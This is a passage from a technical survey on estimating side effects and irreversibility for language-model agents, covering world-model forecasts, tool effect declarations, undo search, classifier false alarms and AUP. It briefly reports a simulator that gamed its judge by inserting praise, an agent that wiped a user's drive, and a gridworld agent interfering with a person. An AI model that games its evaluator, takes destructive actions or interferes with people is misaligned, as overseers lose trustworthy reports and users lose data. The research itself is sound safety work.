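where $o_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ are all observations and actions so far, including the action whose result the model has to predict. The prompt $c$ describes the environment at the start, for example its installed packages and its folders. The function $f_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted output.

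The model reasons before it predicts. In one example, a command was meant to fetch a page from a local web server and pass it to a program that formats data. The model worked out that the machine lacked the software to run the server, so the server had never started and the fetch would fail silently. It therefore predicted that the formatting program would receive no input and raise a specific error.

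To measure fidelity, Zuo and colleagues compared 2,170 predictions with the outputs of real environments. GPT-5.2 rated each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, and the researchers converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100. In separate tests, a program checked whether predictions reflected earlier changes, such as a file the agent had written several turns before. The table gives results for their larger model, which has 397 billion parameters, and for the best model they tested in each case.

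| Environment | Judge's score, 397B model | Judge's score, best model | State tracking, 397B model | State tracking, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 57.73 | 59.18 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 51.2% | 56.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Operating system | 67.89 | 70.20 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 57.2% | 60.9% (their 35B model) |
| Tool calls | 68.24 | 70.10 (GPT-5.4) | 78.0% | 88.0% (GPT-5.4) |

"Operating system" here means a desktop that the agent operates with mouse and keyboard, while the program describes the screen in text. The tool calls use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The judge's score of 57.73 is an average of ratings, not the percentage of predictions that were right. The state-tracking figures are closer to what a penalty needs, and they are lowest in the terminal. Training raised the smaller model's terminal result from 28.0%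 to 46.3% and the larger one's from 42.7% to 51.2%. Stronger general models have come out since these tests and may do better.

The judge's scoring is also too lenient for assessing predictions of side effects. A simulator has no access to what was in a file before the session began, so the judge accepts any plausible content. That is reasonable for training agents, but on the shared server the important question is whether any upload has arrived since last night's backup. A simulated listing with invented file names could get a full score and still give the wrong answer.

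One obvious remedy is to run harmless commands for real and simulate only the risky ones. The agent can list the uploads, read the cleanup script and add the results to $c$. Zuo and colleagues found that simulated environments were less useful for training agents when the simulator lacked a detailed starting state, which suggests that adding these details would help.

They also report a failure that would be serious in a safety check. During training, the model learned to insert praise into its predicted outputs, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because this raised the judge's score. They countered this with program checks and by having the judge compare predictable content exactly. Anyone training a forecaster for a penalty would have to guard against the same failure, since an overly reassuring forecast makes the penalty too small.

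### What the agent sees and what changes

Even a perfect prediction of a command's output would not be enough, because the output may not show what the command changed. On Linux, `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the correct prediction is just the next shell prompt, whether the agent deletes a file from the build cache or the only copy of a contract. The prediction is the same for a command that does nothing.

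The partially observable model from the first section makes the gap precise. Writing $h_t$ for the history so far, the probability of an output is

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{s_{t+1}} P(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

A language world model approximates the probability of each output that an action could produce, but a penalty needs the probability of each state that the action could lead to. Different states can produce the same output, so the output probabilities alone don't determine the state probabilities.

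A world model may well track the state internally without reporting it. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, Deshpande (2026) includes the state of files and databases in the formula but deliberately leaves it out of the model's output, partly to keep the context uncluttered. Deshpande wanted a simulator for training agents, and an agent in training should see only what a real environment would show it. Computing a penalty, however, requires a model that reports changes to the state even when the terminal would show nothing.

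After simulating the deletion, the scaffold can reveal the hidden change by having the world model simulate a folder listing or a checksum of the contract. The designer has to choose which checks to run, and damage that no check covers goes unnoticed. The simulated results also depend on state tracking, for which the best terminal result was 56.1%.

It would be more direct to train the model to predict a list of changes instead of the output. Comparing snapshots taken before and after real commands could supply the correct answers. The fidelity figures from Zuo and colleagues don't show how well this would work, because they measure predicted outputs.

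### Stored knowledge of what tools do

For a fixed set of tools, a designer can write down the effects once. Kovalenko and Redchych did this in EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, mail and tasks. Each tool declares one of four effects:

- pure, which computes a result without touching the environment;
- read, which looks something up;
- write, which makes a change that a later call can correct;
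- destructive, which deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

Each tool also declares whether repeating a call has a further effect, and which resources it reads and writes. Kovalenko and Redchych call this list of resources the tool's footprint. For example, the footprint of the tool that updates an event is that one event. If the event is not yet known, the footprint covers every event.

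A footprint is a very rough transition function that lists the resources a call may change but not their new values. It does not depend on what the call prints, so it also covers silent deletions, provided the declaration is correct.

Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether small models act safely by asking the user before a destructive call, not repeating a write that would create a duplicate, and reading data before changing it. They did not test whether models can predict effects. Before training, their main model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on correct runs, it made none, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

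The caution did not carry over to new tools. In an online shop with 17 tools absent from the training data, the original model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, and the two main trained versions made 37 and 24. The models had not seen the declarations, and Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that training had tied the habit of asking to particular tool names. They then added the declarations to the tool descriptions and renamed the tools in a third of the office training runs. The count fell only from 24 to 19, which was not a statistically significant difference.

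This favours using an ordinary program to read the declarations for an impact penalty. EffectWorld's checker read them without a language model. The results are weak evidence about larger models, since none of the models tested had more than four billion parameters. But Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study by Jiapeng Li (2026) in which even frontier agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where its outcome was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

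Tool declarations are already used outside research. The Model Context Protocol lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, but these marks are advisory under its specification. According to a census of 98,291 tools that Kovalenko and Redchych cite, the marks are common but too coarse to show what a call does.

A shell is the extreme case because one tool can list a folder or erase a disk, so a single label for it is useless and the forecast has to come from the command itself. If Antigravity erased the photographer's drive because of a wrong path, as its own account suggests, the label "destructive" would have applied equally to the intended command and the disastrous one. A program that worked out the full path before running the command would have produced a footprint covering the entire drive.

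### How errors add up over several steps

Some effects appear only after several steps, as in the off-switch test that AUP failed without look-ahead. To look further ahead with a language world model, the scaffold adds each predicted output to the history before predicting the next one, so later predictions are based partly on any earlier mistakes.

If each prediction is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a 20-step rollout is entirely right with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. Raising that to 0.9 would require each prediction to be right about 99.5% of the time. A penalty that compares acting with not acting needs two rollouts. With 0.95 per prediction, both are entirely right with probability about 0.13, although a mistake that occurs in both may cancel out.

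Treating errors as independent is a simplification because, as Zuo and colleagues point out, an error in the first turn carries into all the later ones. If the model wrongly predicts that a deletion failed, every later listing it predicts will include the file. For the same average accuracy, clustered errors leave more rollouts entirely correct than the formula gives, but the faulty rollouts contain more mistakes. Many mistakes, such as a wrong process number, are also harmless because they don't change the penalty. The relevant figure is how often the model predicts the penalized features correctly in a single step, and none of the published scores measures this.

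The nearest available figure is for predictions that an agent states in its own reasoning. Zuo and colleagues compared these predictions with what happened as the agent worked on terminal tasks. World-model training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. At 78.3% per step, and again assuming independence, five predictions in a row would all be correct about 29% of the time.

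Restarting the simulation from the real output after each command stops errors from building up, but it does not help with the command that does the damage, because the penalty for that command has to be computed before it runs. A more promising approach is to run everything in a sealed copy and use the language model only to simulate replies from services that cannot be copied. If two of 20 commands contact such a service, and each simulated reply is right with probability 0.95, the whole rollout is right with probability about 0.90, provided the copy behaves like the original.

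## Estimating whether a command can be undone

Predicting that a command will delete 100 GB of files does not show how serious the deletion is, because the files could be a build cache that the machine can regenerate or customer uploads that have no backup. Relative reachability would capture this difference by checking every state the agent could still reach, but a server has too many states to check. Researchers who study language-model agents have mostly estimated whether the agent could get back to the state it was in before the command, which is a narrower question.

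### One state instead of all states

If an action changes the state from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the action's reversibility is $R(s_{t+1}; s_t)$ in the notation of the first section, which is the reachability of the old state from the new one. Computing it involves only this one target state, rather than the average over all states used in relative reachability. A snapshot can record much of the old state.

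If the agent can return, it has not lost access to any other state either. Once back at $s_t$, it can go on to anything it could have reached before, so for every state $s$

$$R(s_{t+1}; s) \;\ge\; R(s_{t+1}; s_t)\; R(s_t; s)$$

If $\gamma_r = 1$ and the return is certain to succeed, the first factor on the right is 1, so no state is harder to reach than it was before the action.

If the agent cannot return to $s_t$, the "what the hell effect" from the first section appears again. The penalty $1 - R(s_{t+1}; s_t)$ is 1 whether a single command deletes one contract that has no other copy or all the uploads along with their backup.

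A penalty on each action applies again if the agent later runs another irreversible command, but not if the designer measures reversibility from the start of the session. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) measures it this way for robot-control tasks. It calls a state reversible if it is still connected to the starting states, and irreversible if the agent needs outside help to get back to them.

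Under their definition, every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can label all the states by using binary search to find the first irreversible one. A session of 1,000 commands would need about ten checks. But the agent receives the same low reward in every irreversible state. That suits a robot that has pushed an object off a table, since a person puts the object back and training continues. On a server, sending the first email would leave the agent in an irreversible state for the rest of the session, so no later deletion could lower its reward any further.

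### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with four classes. The definitions below come from the paper, and the examples from the shared server.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action does not modify the world state | List the uploads folder |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Create a folder, then remove it |
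| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a follow-up leaves an acceptable result | Delete the build cache, then spend two hours regenerating it |
| Irreversible | No follow-up makes up for the action, or the cost is prohibitive | Delete an upload that has no other copy |

The formal definition of "idempotent" has a fault. Writing $\text{exec}(a)$ for the effect of an action $a$ on the world state, Zhai and colleagues require

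$$\text{exec}(a) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{exec}(a)$$

This condition means only that doing the action twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a flag meets it, even though the first setting changes the flag. Deleting the only copy of a contract with `rm -f` also meets it, because a second deletion has nothing to remove. An irreversible action can therefore pass the formal test for the safest class. The condition that matches the verbal definition is $\text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$, where $\text{id}$ changes nothing.

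This fault did not affect their experiments, because the tools were simulated and each came with its class. The agent planned events, arranged travel or published reports, and the user changed the request partway through. A program then used the classes to find the earliest action that conflicted with the new request, and rolled back to just before it. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, this discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when everything was undone and restarted, and the results were of similar quality. The experiments show that correct classes are useful, but they did not test whether the classes can be estimated.

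Whether an action is compensable or irreversible also depends on what counts as acceptable. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), however, gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

### Backups, permissions and later changes

Zhai and colleagues list creating a file and deleting it as a reversible pair. This holds only if no file already had that name. Copying a new draft over an existing contract also creates a file, but deleting the draft does not restore the contract. Whether a command is reversible therefore depends on the state of the machine as well as on the command.

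*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever has to undo the action must already have permission to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The table applies the first two conditions to one command, `rm contract.pdf`, which the agent runs on the shared server at four in the afternoon.

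| Situation | Class of the deletion |
|---|---|
| The agent has just saved a copy and can write to the uploads folder | Reversible |
| Last night's backup contains the contract, and the agent can restore from it | Reversible until two in the morning |
| Last night's backup contains the contract, but only an administrator can open it | Irreversible for the agent, reversible for the company until two in the morning |
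| The contract arrived after the backup, and the customer still has a copy | Compensable, if the customer agrees to send it again |
| No other copy exists | Irreversible |

The command text is the same in every row. The definition of reachability takes the maximum over the agent's own policies, so a designer also has to decide whether those policies can include asking an administrator for help.

Undoing a command is also harder when someone else has since changed the same file. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's change. A three-way merge, which also uses the agent's version, removed only the agent's edit. When the two edits overlapped, the merge left the conflict unresolved.

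The same problem occurred with SQLite, a small database program. Dropping a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row that another writer had added in the meantime. By the measure $R(s_{t+1}; s_t)$, this is a perfect undo. On a shared machine, the better target is the state that would now exist if the agent had never run its command, which depends on the choice of baseline.

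A standard undo procedure can also fail in an unusual situation. Waghmare and Sufi had provisionally rated a Git commit tool as exactly reversible, because a "soft reset" undoes a commit. But when the agent committed during an unfinished merge, the reset did not restore the record that a merge was under way.

### Learning from the order of events

A program can also estimate reversibility from records of past sessions, without anyone writing down an inverse. Precedence estimation, which Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this using the order in which states occur. If an agent moves back and forth between two states, each comes after the other about equally often, but if it cannot return to the first state, the order is always the same.

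Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, give the definition. For a policy $\pi$ and sessions of at most $T$ steps, the estimated probability that $s'$ comes after $s$ is

$$\psi_{\pi,T}(s', s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\#\{(t,t') : t < t',\; s_t = s,\; s_{t'} = s'\}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\#\{(t,t') : t \ne t',\; s_t = s,\; s_{t'} = s'\}\big]}$$

The numerator counts the pairs of moments in which $s$ occurs first, and the denominator counts the pairs in either order. An action's score is the average of $\psi_{\pi,T}(s', s)$ over the states $s'$ it may lead to.

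Suppose an agent switches a server's maintenance mode on and off, so the record reads off, on, off, on, off. Pairing each "off" with each "on" gives six pairs. "Off" comes first in three of them, so the estimate is 0.5, which suggests the change is reversible. For a deleted contract, the record might read present, present, present, deleted, deleted. "Present" comes first in all six pairs, so the estimate is 1, which suggests the change is irreversible.

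The estimate depends on what the agent happened to do, because $\pi$ generates the records. If the agent never restores a backup, deletion scores 1 even if restoring the file would take only a minute. Sorstkins and colleagues warn that an agent with very regular habits can make the estimate too high or too low, and that a short time window misses slow returns to an earlier state. The score could also be too low if a test environment restores deleted files between tasks within the same record.

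A growing log causes the same problem here as it does for relative reachability. When the state includes the log, no state recurs, so every pair of states occurs in only one order, and listing a folder looks as irreversible as erasing it.

Sorstkins and colleagues count returns directly instead. Their estimate $\Phi(s,a)$ moves towards 1 when the agent gets back to $s$ within $K$ steps of taking action $a$, and towards 0 when it does not. The agent's reward becomes

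$$r' = r - \lambda\,\big(1 - \Phi(s,a)\big)$$

This method uses an impact penalty, with estimated irreversibility as the deviation measure. It was tested in two small gridworlds. In one, where the agent has to avoid a cliff, falls dropped by more than 99.8%. But the method also returned the agent to its previous square whenever a step looked much worse than expected, and tests that removed one part of the method at a time showed that this rollback was the critical part. A simulator can undo any step, including a fall from a cliff, so the result provides little evidence about how well the penalty works without rollback.

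Learning $\Phi$ on a real server would cause the damage that the penalty is supposed to prevent. Suppose the agent's estimate that it can undo a deletion starts at 0.5, and each outcome moves the estimate a tenth of the way to 1 if the agent recovers the earlier state, or to 0 if it doesn't. After ten deletions that are never undone, the estimate has fallen only to $0.5 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.17$. The agent could practise in disposable copies of the server, but its estimates would be right for the server only if the copies had the same backups and permissions.

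### Searching for an inverse

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that, before an agent makes a tool call, looks for a way to undo it. A person first records the relations between the tools in a domain, using five types of relation. Each type determines a score between 0 and 1.

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$, inverse | Another tool undoes the change exactly | $w$ |
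| $T_2$, bounded reversal | The tool can reverse its own change while a stated condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| $T_3$, compensation | Another tool makes up for the change at a cost | $w\,(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| $T_4$, consumption | The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| $T_5$, external effect | The call delivers something to a person or an outside system | 0 |

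Here $w$ is the author's confidence in the entry, and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the size of the unavoidable loss, such as a cancellation fee. POLAR works backwards through the proposed calls, looks up a way to undo each one, and checks any conditions against the current database. The score of the whole undo sequence is the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(u_1, \dots, u_n) = \min_i\, \phi(u_i)$$

POLAR blocks the call if this score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. For example, an undo sequence might consist of an exact inverse with $w = 0.95$, which scores 0.95, and a compensation with $w = 0.9$ and $w_{\text{loss}} = 0.2$, which scores $0.9 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.72$. The sequence scores 0.72, so POLAR blocks the call.

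The score combines doubt about an entry with the value lost in recovery, so an undo that is certain to work but loses 28% of the value would also score 0.72. A penalty based on the minimum would also ignore how many losses there are. Ten cancellations that each score 0.81 would all pass, even though the customer would pay ten fees. POLAR adds up the losses only when choosing among sequences that have already passed.

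Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, where agents handle simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain, with and without POLAR. The table shows how average task reward changed with POLAR on.

| Domain | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.12 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
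| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.03 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.24 (gpt-oss-120B) |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.05 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.06 (Qwen3.5-27B) |

Airline reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models, but only eight of the 18 combinations improved. Gemini Flash-Lite's airline gain is doubtful, because it shrank from 0.109 to 0.067, with a confidence interval that included zero, when Kang and colleagues compared only runs of the same tasks that had finished without errors. The two models that did best without POLAR, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, earned less reward with it in both the airline and the shop.

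Task reward does not measure prevented harm either, and nobody checked whether the blocked calls would have been harmful. In the shop, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers legitimately ask for.

The airline gains may come from stopping a weak agent from making changes, rather than from the search for an inverse. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues switched off parts of POLAR's knowledge. The airline has no exact inverses, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. A version that accepted only exact inverses therefore blocked nearly every change, yet it raised reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

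Applying POLAR to a shell would also require far more entries. One entry can describe an airline tool such as "cancel reservation", but a shell would need relations for each command and for the situations in which an inverse works.

### Labels from language models

A language model could label commands that no table covers, but few published tests address this directly. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) classifies the effects of operating mobile apps, with input from experts, and tests whether language models can recognize those effects. Giving the models the classification improved their reasoning, but they still could not reliably identify the subtler or more complex effects.

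Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on a five-level scale from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, which covers disclosures to outsiders and any call the system does not recognize. They drafted the ratings with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, again with AI assistance. Of his 148 ratings, 139 were AI proposals that he approved in batches. Only 75 of the 148 (50.7%) matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

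This figure doesn't measure accuracy, since neither set of ratings is known to be correct. The sample also had an unusually large share of tools from the middle of the scale, where disagreement is more likely than for plain reads. Some differences came from the assumptions behind the labels, such as who would perform the recovery and whether an outsider might notice the change. Others were mistakes, such as when an AI rated a browser search tool as read-only and missed an option that saves the results to a file.

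Little is known about how reliably a language model labels raw shell commands. A handwritten list avoids the model's mistakes, but the available lists do not necessarily measure reversibility. *CARE* (2026) uses a lexicon of about 250 shell commands, sorted into nine risk classes with weights from 0 to 1. It gives `mv`, which moves files, a weight of 0.15, and `chmod`, which changes permissions, a weight of 0.75. Yet `mv` can overwrite the only copy of a contract, while a permission change is easy to undo if somebody noted the old setting. The weights may be sensible measures of security risk, but a penalty that used them to estimate irreversibility would often rank these two commands in the wrong order.

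### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms if irreversible commands are rare. In an Anthropic study, Claude labelled 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's API, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. This figure is a rough estimate, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons.

Claude labeled only 0.8% of the calls irreversible, so false alarms cannot exceed 0.8% of the calls. But that figure does not limit how many irreversible calls Claude missed. If Claude recognized only half of the irreversible calls and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 1.6%.

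Suppose 1% of commands are irreversible. Suppose also that a classifier has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, meaning that it flags 95% of the irreversible commands and correctly passes 95% of the others. Out of 10,000 commands, the expected counts are

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 irreversible commands | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 other commands | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, or about 16%. An agent that refused every flagged command would therefore refuse about five harmless commands for each irreversible one it blocked. Specificity would have to rise to about 99%, at the same sensitivity, for half of the alarms to be correct.

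A flagged command is still about 300 times as likely to be irreversible as an unflagged one, at about 16% versus 0.05%. A penalty could use these probabilities instead of treating every flagged command as irreversible.

Separating reads from writes first would considerably reduce false alarms. *SABER* (2025) reports that only 14% to 18% of steps in airline and retail tasks changed the environment. If 1,600 of the 10,000 commands are writes, including all 100 irreversible commands, the classifier has only 1,500 harmless writes to judge. It wrongly flags 75 of these and correctly flags 95 irreversible commands, so 56% of its 170 alarms are correct. This assumes that the filter for reads is perfect and that the classifier stays 95% specific on writes, which are harder to judge than reads.

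*SABER* also found that the odds of success were 55% to 96% lower for each write a run made above or below the number in a correct run. The estimates vary between models, and the paper gives inconsistent figures in different sections. The corresponding drop for reads was never more than 19%. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the benchmark judges a run largely by the changes it leaves in a database.

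Before each write, the *SABER* system reminds the agent of the rules and asks the user to confirm. With both measures, GPT-5's success rate on the airline tasks rose by 17.3 percentage points. The users were simulated, and a language model decided which calls were writes, but the paper doesn't report how accurate it was. On coding tasks, where the agent uses a shell, the system could give only the reminders.

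Finer reversibility classes may not reduce interruptions compared with separating reads from writes. Waghmare and Sufi applied both approaches to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs. Asking for approval before every write would have produced 1,895 requests, while a guard that combined their reversibility classes with a check on where data might go would have produced 1,904.

### Predicted and executed undo

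POLAR proposes an undo sequence but never runs it, so a wrong entry in its tables can go unnoticed until someone needs the inverse. Other systems carry out the undo. According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it builds a workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS, which repairs cloud systems, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and a separate undo agent reverts them if a measure of severity gets worse.

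The penalty has to be computed before the command runs, so testing the undo on the real system would come too late. Using the sandboxes and forks from the previous section, a scaffold could run the command in a copy, run the proposed inverse, and compare snapshots. Waghmare and Sufi's database and Git tests did roughly this on small test files and exposed failures that the tools' ratings had missed. Such a test shows whether the inverse works now, but not whether the backup will still exist tomorrow.

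A scaffold can also make an action reversible by saving the old data first. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a snapshot of the affected files or records before any action that the system classifies as destructive or irreversible. If the system misclassifies a deletion as harmless, it takes no snapshot. *NaSh* (2025) avoids the need for classification by recording the file changes of each shell command in its own layer. The layers form an undo log that lets the user reverse even mistakes nobody expected. Neither method can recall data that has left the machine, and *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems.

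With either method available, a penalty on irreversibility would encourage the agent to copy anything before deleting it. This is useful in most tasks but conflicts with the request to free disk space. If the agent deletes 100 GB of uploads and the undo log keeps them on the same disk, the disk is as full as before. The agent would have to store the copy on another machine or delete the build cache instead, which needs no copy.

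## Estimating lost options and future task ability

Whether a command can be undone is only a rough guide to how much harm it does. Suppose the agent on the shared server moves all customer uploads to a tape archive at another site. The move is reversible because every file can be restored unchanged on request, but the tapes take a week to arrive, and until then nobody can help a customer who needs a contract. Deleting the only copy of a three-year-old crash log is irreversible but probably harms nobody.

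Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a bound that shows how much the length of the return trip matters. Take any goal that gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the agent can get from one state to another and back, and the longer of the two trips takes $k$ steps, then the total it can achieve for that goal differs between the two states by at most

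$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

With one step per hour and $\gamma = 0.99$, no goal can yield more than 100 in total. A change that takes an hour to undo can alter that total by at most 1, while one that takes a week can alter it by up to 82.

Some irreversible acts also do more harm than others, but a reversibility reward doesn't account for this. Once an agent is bound to lose the reward through one irreversible act, it has no reason to avoid others, which is called the "what the hell effect". Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tested this in a puzzle where boxes stand between the agent and some coins, and the coins disappear permanently when the agent collects them. An agent with a reversibility reward lost that reward by collecting the coins, so it pushed the boxes against walls, just as an agent without the reward did.

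Returning to the starting state is only one future task. Protecting many future tasks would give the agent a reason to spare the boxes, and AUP already does something similar with its auxiliary goals.

### AUP beyond gridworlds

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a large grid lives or dies at every step, depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy adjacent cells. SafeLife levels have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The original AUP goals gave each observation its own random reward, and learning Q-functions for such goals in SafeLife would take far too much experience.

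Instead, Turner and colleagues derived the auxiliary reward from what the agent sees.

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and saves its observations. A program uses them to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation, here into a single number, and tries to rebuild the observation from it. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
2. Over the next million steps, the agent learns a Q-function for this reward.
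3. The program freezes the Q-function, and a new agent trains on the real task for 3.9 million steps. Its penalty is $\lambda\,|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)|$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose what the number should represent. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the state of the green cells at the end of each run with the state they would have reached without the agent. The task reward ignores green cells. The table compares AUP with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, trained without a penalty.

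| Task | What earns reward | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Creating gray cells in marked areas | Higher than PPO's | 28% |
| append-still | The same, with more green cells to disturb | Lower than PPO's | 63% |
| append-spawn | The same, with yellow cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |
| prune-still-easy | Removing red cells | Similar to PPO's | About 75% |

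The 28% figure may be too low. In separate runs on append-still-easy with the same default settings, side effects were just over half of PPO's, and the results varied with the randomly generated levels.

Turner and colleagues also tested a penalty on the difference between the current board and the starting one. On append-still and prune-still-easy, this simpler penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. On append-spawn, where the board changes by itself, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. A server also changes without the agent acting, so this result is evidence against penalizing the raw difference between server snapshots.

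Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary reward is enough because, as in the gridworlds, an agent's prospects for different goals rise and fall together. Their results only partly fit this explanation. If it were complete, adding more auxiliary rewards should not hurt, yet the agents did poorly with four or eight. The choice of random reward also mattered. When the reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels instead of the autoencoder's output, AUP removed 48% of the side effects on append-spawn but almost none on prune-still-easy.

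The agents were also tested on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of those levels. Turner and colleagues note that AUP had not yet been evaluated in partially observable environments, which include every shell. An autoencoder that compressed terminal output into one number would probably track whatever varies most, such as the length of the output, and the loss of one contract would hardly change that number.

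### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues begin with the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. In their method, a future task is a goal state $g_i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach it from state $s$. The agent receives a bonus for the tasks it could still do:

$$\text{bonus}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F_i\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

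Here $F_i$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal.

This bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a person who eats it. Once the person has eaten the sushi, no future task can involve it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that starts from $s'$, the state that the baseline policy would have led to. A task now counts only when both agents reach the goal:

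$$V_i(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent never reaches any goal that involves it, so a task with such a goal is worth 0 whatever the real agent does. The real agent also gains nothing by making a task easier. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and the reference agent needs five steps, the task is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ whether the real agent needs three steps or five, and $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ if it needs eight.

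In an environment without randomness, this formula creates the same incentives as relative reachability. With the filter and exact values, the agent avoided both interference and side effects on all four boards where the exact method ran. Without the filter, it took the sushi every time. The exact method ran out of memory on a board with three boxes. On that board, a neural network that estimated the values reduced side effects from 3 per episode to 1.04, which left about a third of them.

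### A bank of tasks in plain language

For language-model agents, the useful part of this method is that it scores tasks. Nobody can write out a server's state in full, but anyone can write "send this customer her contract at nine tomorrow". A designer could collect many such tasks in a bank and estimate how likely each is to succeed after the proposed action and after the no-op. Writing these probabilities as $p_i^a$ and $p_i^\varnothing$, and giving the tasks weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, a penalty could be

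$$d_{\text{bank}}(a) = \sum_i w_i \max\big(p_i^\varnothing - p_i^a,\; 0\big)$$

Deadlines in the task descriptions replace the discount factor. A task that would fail anyway has $p_i^\varnothing = 0$ and adds nothing to the penalty, so the filter is the same as before.

The table applies this to the shared server at four in the afternoon, when the agent has to free 100 GB and might delete old uploads, including the contract. All the probabilities are invented.

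| Future task | End the turn | Delete the cache | Delete old uploads | Run the email script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a customer her contract at nine tomorrow | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Build and release a fix by five today | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accept a 5 GB upload at nine tomorrow | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Announce maintenance by email and get half the users to read it | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
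| Report this month's invoice totals by six today | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Penalty with equal weights** | **0** | **0.16** | **0.19** | **0.04** |

If the agent ends its turn, the disk will be full by seven in the morning, so the server won't be able to accept the new upload at nine. Both deletions would make that task possible, but the formula leaves out this gain. AUP uses absolute values, so it would count the gain and raise the penalties to 0.32 for the cache, 0.38 for the uploads and 0.14 for the script. It would penalize the agent for freeing the space the engineer asked for.

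More worryingly, deleting the cache gets almost the same penalty as deleting the uploads, although the machine can regenerate the cache in two hours and the uploads cannot be recovered. The penalties are close because each deletion ruins exactly one task in the bank. If the designer adds four tasks that each require a different deleted upload, the penalty for deleting the uploads rises to 0.53 and the penalty for deleting the cache falls to 0.09. The penalties therefore depend largely on which tasks are in the bank.

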